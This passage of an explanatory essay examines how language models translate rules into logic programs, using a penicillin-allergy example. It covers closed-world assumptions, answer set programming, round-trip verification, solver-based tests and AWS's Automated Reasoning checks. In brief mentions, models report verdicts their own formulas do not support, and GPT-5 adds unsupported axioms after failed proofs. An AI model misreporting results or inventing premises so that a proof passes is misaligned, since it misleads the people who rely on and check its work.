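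The models also made these decisions without a solver. The results show that errors about missing facts carry over into actions, but they don't show whether a formal program would have made the errors more or less visible.

### The case for formal reasoning

Prose has the same problem, arguably in a worse form. A model that writes "Anna isn't allergic, so she may have penicillin" relies on the same assumption as the program, and the sentence doesn't show where "isn't allergic" came from. The model may also leave the step out. In the program, the condition "not allergic(X)" appears in a specific rule, so a reviewer can find it, ask what it means, replace it with explicit negation and run the program again. If the model rewrites its prose argument with one assumption changed, the reviewer can't be sure that the rest of the reasoning stayed the same.

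A solver also applies its conventions every time, unlike the models that reverted to the ordinary "not" when they reasoned in prose. It can't add a reasonable-seeming assumption halfway through a contract. When models did this and reported verdicts that their own formulas did not support, running Z3 on those formulas exposed the mismatch.

The British Nationality Act project gives the argument some historical support. The program ran inside a system called APES, which asked the user for any fact it needed and could not derive. Before confirming that a man named Peter was a British citizen, it asked whether he had ever renounced his citizenship or had it taken away by the government. A plain Prolog program would have assumed that neither had happened. Users could also type "why" to learn the purpose of a question and "how" to see the rules behind an answer, including the step that Peter had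 not ceased to be a citizen. For vague conditions, Sergot and colleagues suggested qualified answers such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

Writing the Act as rules also exposed gaps in it. The Act doesn't specify when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen, so the group chose the day the baby was found and recorded this as their own assumption. They also noticed that if the parents turn up later and don't qualify, the program withdraws the baby's citizenship, which the Act makes no provision for. A lawyer could have spotted both gaps by reading carefully, but the program can't run until someone chooses a date for the first. Sergot and colleagues admit they found less imprecision in the Act than they had expected.

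Computers can also compare formal texts in ways that would be very hard with prose. Dai and colleagues have a language model translate each task into two artificial languages, designed so that the same idea needs a differently structured formula in each. They accept a translation only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The model is less likely to make the same mistake twice when it can't reuse the structure of its first attempt. Compared with the best of three other methods, their method raised the share of accepted translations that were correct by 12.0 percent on one set of programming tasks and by 42.9 percent on another. On the second set, accepted translations that allowed all the correct outputs also rejected 96.2 percent of faulty programs, up from 78.3 percent. In one case, disagreement between the two versions revealed that the task description was ambiguous.

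These are strong points, and they hold best for assumptions that someone has written down. A reviewer or a program can find an added axiom, a strict "all" or an odd choice of predicate in the text. The closed-world assumption, completion and unique names usually don't appear there, because they are built into the language. A reviewer could read every line of the clinic's program without finding the sentence "whatever is not recorded is false". The Prolog manual describes the convention, but a nurse or a patient will not have read it.

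Comparing translations has the same limit. Both of Dai and colleagues' artificial languages abbreviate a single underlying logic, so they share its assumptions. If a model translated Anna's rule into two languages that both used default negation, a solver would find the translations equivalent, and both would permit penicillin. Comparing default with explicit negation would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to suspect that it matters. Even then, a solver can only establish that the two versions are not equivalent. As Dai and colleagues note, only the user knows the intended meaning, so no program can check a formula against it.

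APES avoided this problem because its builders designed it to ask about missing facts. Without those questions, the same Prolog rules would have returned a definite answer about Peter. Many current systems do not ask such questions, including the Prolog pipeline whose instructions tell the model to treat a failed query as false.

The claim that people can simply read the premises is the weakest part of the case. Sergot and colleagues wrote that rules in logic are "easy to understand" for beginners and experts alike, but reported no test of this. The capture-the-flag experiment counts against the claim, at least for specifications about behaviour over time. A formal text is easier than prose to test for a wrong assumption, but it is much less certain that people can find one more easily by reading it.

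### Guaranteed safe AI

The stakes are higher if the formal text is meant to make a powerful AI system safe. Brunello and colleagues consider reliable translation into logic especially important for approaches to AI safety that regard formal guarantees as essential, citing a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and others. The central idea of this approach, known as guaranteed safe AI, is that a verifier should prove, within a mathematical model of the world, that an AI system meets a safety specification.

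Such a proof depends on both the specification and the model of the world, and either can contain a hidden assumption. For example, an automated pharmacy might have a proof that it never gives penicillin to an allergic patient. If the world model represents a patient's allergies by the entries in the clinic's records, the proof covers only recorded allergies, however carefully the specification is worded. A reader who checks only the specification would miss this closed-world assumption because it is in the world model.

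Proving more about a system doesn't make its specification match what people want. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which translates English requirements into temporal logic, adds a round of feedback in ordinary language before verification. The feedback is supposed to establish that the specification is the one its author intended, and verification then establishes that the system meets it. *Intent Formalization* describes a workflow called TiCoder, in which the user approves or rejects sample tests instead of reading formulas, and the system drops candidate programs that don't fit those answers.

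*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that only the user can check whether a specification matches their intent, because only the user knows what they meant, and that the specification should therefore look as much like ordinary language as possible. In Anna's case, however, the plain wording "if she needs it and is not allergic" fits all three versions of the clinic's rule, so a language that reads like English could hide the difference that the user most needs to see. The paper does address, as a separate design question, how to keep users from wrongly believing that a specification matches their intent.

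When a system affects many people, it is also unclear who "the user" is. The insurer and the traveller would approve different translations of the same policy, and each would be right about their own intentions.

### An experiment to compare program and prose

The argument about visibility depends on whether people notice a wrong assumption more often in formal logic than in prose, which the studies above don't test. Siu and colleagues tested whether people can judge formal specifications, but didn't include a prose alternative. Belardinelli and colleagues tested how models handle missing facts, but used neither a solver nor human readers. A direct test would give nurses the same patient records and the same recommendation, with different explanations. One group would see only the recommendation. Others would also see a prose explanation, the logic program, or the program with a sentence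 such as "her record contains no allergy". Researchers would then measure whether each nurse asks the patient about allergies before giving the drug.

Some of the records should come from patients whom the clinic has questioned thoroughly, so that an empty field is good evidence that there was nothing to record. Otherwise a nurse who distrusts every empty field would get a perfect score. Participants should also rate their confidence, because a formal explanation could leave accuracy unchanged and still make people surer of a wrong answer. If the program alone did no better than prose, but the program with the added sentence did, the wording would matter more than the logic.

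A second experiment could test whether people choose a translation because of the answer it gives. Two groups would translate the same insurance policy into a program, using the same list of acceptable ways to write "unless". One group would earn a bonus if its program approved a claim, and the other if its program refused the same claim. If the groups chose different kinds of negation, checking each program against the policy would reveal no error, because both kinds are on the list.

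## Stating the assumptions and testing them

A clinic can make its program's assumptions easier to find without waiting for such experiments. In the Prolog system of Mensfelt and colleagues, for example, someone who receives a program without the translating model's instructions never sees the closed-world assumption. One remedy is to write the assumption into the program, where a reviewer can read, question and delete it.

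### Declaring which records are complete

Suppose the clinic considers its allergy records complete for patients who have filled in an allergy questionnaire. Answer set programming can express this by combining both kinds of negation:

```
-allergic(X) :- questionnaire(X), not allergic(X).
may_receive(X) :- needs(X), -allergic(X).
-may_receive(X) :- allergic(X).
```

By the first rule, a patient who has filled in the questionnaire and has no allergy entry is not allergic. The other two rules permit penicillin for a patient who needs it and is not allergic, and forbid it for an allergic patient.

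Anna has no allergy entry and no questionnaire on file, so the solver derives neither a permission nor a prohibition, and the answer is "unknown". If she fills in the questionnaire and reports no allergy, the answer becomes "yes". A reviewer who distrusts the questionnaires can delete the first rule and see which answers change to "unknown". If a clerk forgets to file a questionnaire, the patient has to answer an extra question but is in no danger.

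An answer of "unknown" is more useful if the system also reports which condition is missing. When Belardinelli and colleagues tested whether models ask for information, they also recorded whether a model should ask about the requested action or the first unconfirmed condition. Asking the nurse whether Anna has filled in a questionnaire gives the nurse something to look up, whereas asking whether Anna may receive penicillin would only repeat the nurse's question.

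The program cannot detect a false declaration. For example, if the questionnaire covers only food allergies, the solver will still conclude that Anna has no penicillin allergy. Declarations also work better as code than as instructions in a prompt, since several models did not apply a declared list that a solver would have applied every time.

### Asking a model to judge completeness

A clinic might prefer to let a language model judge whether a record is complete. Min and colleagues tried several prompts for this. One gave the rule that "no" requires evidence covering the whole question. Others added instructions to choose "unknown" when in doubt, to review the first answer, or to reason step by step. Another asked for a coverage certificate, the written comparison of question and evidence that Min and colleagues also used to trace the models' mistakes.

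In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of wrong "no" answers when "unknown" was correct, and the second is the percentage of wrong "unknown" answers when "no" was correct:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, review of first answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
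| Rule, step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Coverage certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |

Many of these changes only replaced one kind of error with the other. Telling Qwen to review its first answer made it much less likely to give a wrong "no" but more than tripled its wrong "unknown" answers. The same instruction led Haiku and Gemma to give more wrong "no" answers and fewer wrong "unknown" answers.

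Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall accuracy of these five prompts for all three models. But it helped little with lists that were only implied to be incomplete, such as a highlights digest. For those lists, the models still got both items right in only 6 to 15 percent of pairs.

The gap was similar on real conference proceedings, where certificates raised Haiku's accuracy from 33 to 100 percent on lists that were complete but too narrow for the question, and only from 3 to 12 percent on partial lists. A certificate may be more useful to a person than to the model, because someone who knows the source can correct "complete list of papers" to "selected papers" without reading any logic.

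### Letting a solver apply the chosen reading

Once someone has chosen a reading of "not", a solver can apply it more reliably than a small language model. Bao and colleagues tested this on 44 programs under the well-founded semantics. The models answered directly, answered after writing down the value of every statement, or only translated the rules and left the reasoning to a solver. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, leaving out responses without a readable answer:

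| Model | Direct answer | Values written down first | Translation plus solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59 | 82 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 62 | 69 | 89 |
| Llama3-8B | 49 | 62 | 74 |

If unreadable responses count as errors, the solver still raises DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 45 to 77 percent and Llama3-8B's from 48 to 70 percent, but writing down the values no longer helps Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B produced a usable program in 42 of the 44 cases, so some of its programs must have run but encoded the rules incorrectly.

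The test made translation easier because each sentence corresponded to one rule and the instructions specified how to write "unless". The solver also did not choose the interpretation, so this remedy would not help a clinic that had chosen the wrong one.

Bao and colleagues also trained small models on explanations that a solver had checked. On new puzzles worded as stories, like those in the training data, Gemma-3-4b improved from 18 to 40 correct answers out of 44. When the same puzzles used abstract sentences about "proposition x", its score went from 30 to 28. Training on one kind of wording therefore gives little assurance about how well a model will handle text worded differently, such as a hospital manual.

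### Running one program under several readings

If nobody has chosen a reading, a system can run the program under every reading and warn when the answers differ. Bao and colleagues did this to build their benchmark, and limited Prolog searches that might never end to 2.5 seconds. They did not measure how often such warnings would catch mistakes in ordinary questions.

The pattern of answers helps locate the problem. If a statement is true in some stable models but not all, the rules leave a choice open, as with the two nurses. If the test for "some model" returns "no" and the test for "every model" returns "yes", the program has no stable model, and its author should look for a contradiction or a loop.

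This comparison would not produce a warning about Anna, because all four readings treat her missing allergy entry as false. To catch her case, the system must also vary the missing fact. Answer set programs can do this with curly brackets, which make a statement optional. Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-ARC*, use them to translate "some people are dependent on coffee", so that each person may or may not be. The same notation works for Anna's allergy:

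```
{ allergic(anna) }.
needs(anna).
may_receive(X) :- needs(X), not allergic(X).
```

This program has two stable models. In one, Anna is allergic and the solver does not derive permission. In the other, she is not allergic and may receive penicillin. Because the models give different answers, the system can report that the answer depends on a fact nobody has recorded. It can repeat the test for every predicate that follows a "not", except those whose records someone has declared complete. In a large program this could produce more warnings than anyone would read, which is a good reason to write the declarations first.

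### Writing tests along with the program

LLM-ARC adds another safeguard by having the language model write tests for its own program. A test can add facts and specify what the solver must derive in every stable model, in at least one, or in none. It can also require the added facts to cause a contradiction. If a test fails, the solver returns an explanation and the language model revises its work. With GPT-4 Turbo and eight worked examples in the prompt, adding tests raised accuracy on the reasoning benchmark FOLIO from 74.6 to 81.2 percent. With twenty examples, accuracy rose less, from 83.3 to 85.8 percent.

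An obvious test for the clinic adds allergic(anna) and checks that permission disappears. The original program passes this test, but it would fail one that forbids permission when the record contains nothing about allergies. A model that applies the closed-world assumption by default is unlikely to write that second test. Kalyanpur and colleagues acknowledge that tests can miss the intended meaning or pass for the wrong reason. Someone who works at the clinic should therefore add a few tests, especially for empty fields.

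### Comparing independent translations

A sentence that a model translates differently each time is probably ambiguous. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. For each pair of translations, a solver searched for a situation in which one was true and the other false. It found such a situation for 12 of the 64 requirements.

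Two of the requirements set limits for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed at exactly 200, and the solver returned that value as an example. An engineer can decide which limit applies at 200 without reading the formulas. In the experiment, the language model reworded the 12 requirements until their translations agreed. Agreement shows that the new wording is clear, but the wording may set a limit the engineers did not want, so the system gives it to a user for review.

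The solver also tested whether any requirement was redundant because the others already guaranteed it. Under one requirement, the machine must switch to a bypass mode if the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves its permitted range. Under another, the conductivity must be within that range. The formal version treated the second requirement as a fact about every situation, so the conductivity could never leave the range and the solver flagged the bypass requirement as redundant. But "must" in the second requirement presumably describes a target that a faulty machine could miss, and the bypass is needed when that happens. The warning therefore exposed an assumption that the translator had added.

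### Round-trip verification

Another check translates a formula back into English and then into logic again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, it translates the formula back into English.
3. In another call, it translates the new English sentence into a second formula.
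4. A solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

If the formulas differ, a model identifies the step that first changed the meaning and repairs it, for up to three rounds. Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. These percentages of rules passed:

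| Rules and translating model | Before repair | After repair | After repair, with Claude locating the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

A pass is some evidence that the first formula is faithful. A separate language model compared the original rules with their back-translations and classified about 16 percent of those that passed as unrelated or contradictory, compared with 29 percent of those that failed. One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. A faithful formula can therefore fail because of an error in a later translation step. Exceptions were a recurring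 difficulty, because the English back-translation sometimes turned an exception into a positive rule, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning.

The more serious limitation is that a mistake passes if it survives the whole trip. Suppose the clinic's policy is that a patient who needs penicillin may receive it once a clinician has confirmed that she is not allergic. The first translation leaves out the confirmation:

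$$\forall x\,\big((\text{Needs}(x) \land \neg\text{Allergic}(x)) \rightarrow \text{MayReceive}(x)\big)$$

The back-translation is "A patient who needs penicillin and is not allergic may receive it." The second translator sees only this sentence and writes the same formula. The solver correctly finds the two formulas equivalent, but neither requires a clinician to confirm anything. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot detect an omission that both formulas share.

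The closed-world assumption would pass in the same way if both formal versions were logic programs with default negation, even if the English sentence between them used the more careful wording "has no allergy on record".

### How Amazon reports an open question

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with an organization's rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the tool extracts rules and variables from a document such as a staff handbook and writes them as formulas of classical logic. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the exchange into premises and claims, and a solver compares these with the rules.

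In one example, full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. If an employee mentions being full-time and having worked for 18 months, the tool labels the claim that they are eligible "valid". If the employee doesn't mention length of service, the rules neither prove nor refute the claim, so the tool labels it "satisfiable" and returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. A difference between the scenarios, such as 18 months of service in one and 6 in the other, shows what information is missing. AWS recommends that the developer rewrite the answer, ask the user about the missing condition, or deliver the answer with a caveat.

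With the clinic's rule, the claim that Anna may receive penicillin would also be "satisfiable", with an allergy in one scenario and none in the other, so the nurse would know to ask about allergies. But a variable's description guides the translation and could reintroduce the assumption that Anna has no allergy. AWS advises developers to include special cases in these descriptions, such as "Set to 0 for new hires". If a developer wrote "set to false if nobody mentions an allergy", the result for Anna would become "valid". The report would still list "not allergic" among the premises, so a careful reader could find the assumption.

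A "satisfiable" result can also mean that a rule is missing. Suppose Anna is known to be allergic and the chatbot answers that she may receive penicillin. The result is still "satisfiable", because the clinic's rule permits penicillin for patients without an allergy but does not forbid it for those with one. The claim becomes "invalid" only if the developer adds the prohibition.

The tool also reports how many of its language models produced equivalent translations. Differences are a useful warning, but translations that all rest on the same assumption will match. A "valid" result covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. If the rules have no variable for fake notes, the claim may count as valid, with "fake doctor's note" listed separately as untranslated.

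In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. This best-case figure does not measure how well the tool handles an incomplete record or a badly written rule.

### Listing each premise with its source

The Amazon tool also produces a report that divides the source document into numbered statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. Readers can use these links to find rules with no basis in the text, like the axioms GPT-5 added after failed proofs. A coverage score shows how much of the document the rules represent.

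An ordinary list of rules and facts would still omit the assumption about Anna, so the list should also include every "not" condition that the solver relied on:

| Premise behind the answer | Source |
|---|---|
| Anna needs penicillin | today's prescription |
| A patient who needs penicillin may receive it unless she is allergic | the clinic's policy |
| Anna is not allergic | none; the solver found no allergy entry |

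A nurse does not need to know any logic to question the last row.

### Auditing the penicillin program

Hall and Eiers tested whether a formal text is sensitive to mistakes by writing a faulty version of each of their 64 requirements and substituting them one at a time. One original requires the machine to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and the faulty version requires the opposite. None of the substitutions produced a contradiction, so a consistency check would have missed them all. The solver detected 63 of the 64 when it compared each faulty formula with the original.

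A similar method works for hidden commitments. You reverse one assumption, keep everything else the same, and run the program again. Here is the version for SWI-Prolog, in which "\+" means default negation:

```
:- dynamic allergic/1.
needs(anna).
may_receive(X) :- needs(X), \+ allergic(X).
```

The first line makes Prolog accept a predicate with no entries. An answer set solver does not need this line and can use curly brackets to leave open whether a fact is true. The program's original answer is "yes".

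| Commitment | How to reverse it | New answer | Question for the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1: an empty allergy table is normal | delete the line | error | Is the program connected to Anna's allergy records? |
| Line 2: the recorded need is still current | leave the need open | unknown | Does Anna still need penicillin? |
| Line 2: all of Anna's records are under this name | allow other names for her | yes | Has Anna been a patient under another name or number? |
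| Line 3: "allergic" means allergic to penicillin | let it mean any allergy | yes | If there is an entry, what was the reaction to? |
| Line 3: no entry means no allergy | leave the allergy open | unknown | Has anyone asked Anna about penicillin, and what did she answer? |
| Line 3: allergy is the only exception | add "no other medical objection" and leave it open | unknown | Could another illness or medicine make penicillin unsafe for her? |
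| Line 3: no other rule grants permission | allow other rules that do | yes | none for this answer |
| Line 3: "not" has Prolog's meaning | use the well-founded or stable-model reading | yes | none for this answer |
| Query: permission is what the nurse wants to know | ask whether penicillin is safe | unknown, since no rule concerns safety | Do you want to know what the policy permits or what is safe for Anna? |

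Five of the nine reversals change the answer. The nurse should start with the missing allergy entry, because Anna may be able to settle it at once and a mistake could seriously harm her. If Anna says she has taken penicillin before without a reaction, the nurse can record her answer with the date. The program then has a sourced premise instead of an assumption, and a doctor can judge whether that evidence is good enough.

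The other four commitments may matter later. For example, allowing Anna to have other names changes nothing while the allergy table is empty. If a colleague then enters a penicillin allergy for "A. Novak", the program still answers "yes" for Anna, but allowing other names now changes the answer to "unknown". The clinic therefore has to repeat the audit when its records change, even if nobody has edited the rules.
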